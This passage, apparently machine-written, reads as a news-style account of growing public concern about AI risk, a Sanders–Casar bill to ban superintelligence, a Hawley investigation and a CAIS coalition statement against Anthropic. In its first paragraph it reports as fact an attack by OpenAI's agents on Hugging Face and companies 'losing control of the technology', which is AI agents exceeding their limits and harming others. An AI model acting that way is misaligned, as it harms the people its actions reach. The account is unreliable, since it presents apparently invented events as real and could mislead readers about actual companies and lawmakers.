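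Politicians also made the connection. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Sanders justified it by citing frequent news of companies "losing control of the technology", with potentially "cataclysmic results". Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Newton, the incidents and a general shift in opinion against AI had made the public more willing to take the larger danger seriously.

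In September, people came to link accidents more closely with catastrophe, mainly because some accidents now looked like early steps towards one. They also came to associate fear of extinction less with the small subculture where it had developed. CAIS reported on the surge in its newsletter under a headline about a resignation that "Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye", crediting the researcher who resigned.

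The coalition that CAIS joined in November loosened the link a little further. Its statement against Anthropic brought together people known for work on bias and people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and the first group didn't have to accept that forecast. Someone could now join a CAIS campaign without being what the press calls a doomer. But in the statement the coalition judged Anthropic unsafe without citing robustness tests or any of CAIS's own benchmarks, so a reader new to the subject would have learned nothing from it about ML safety as a branch of engineering.
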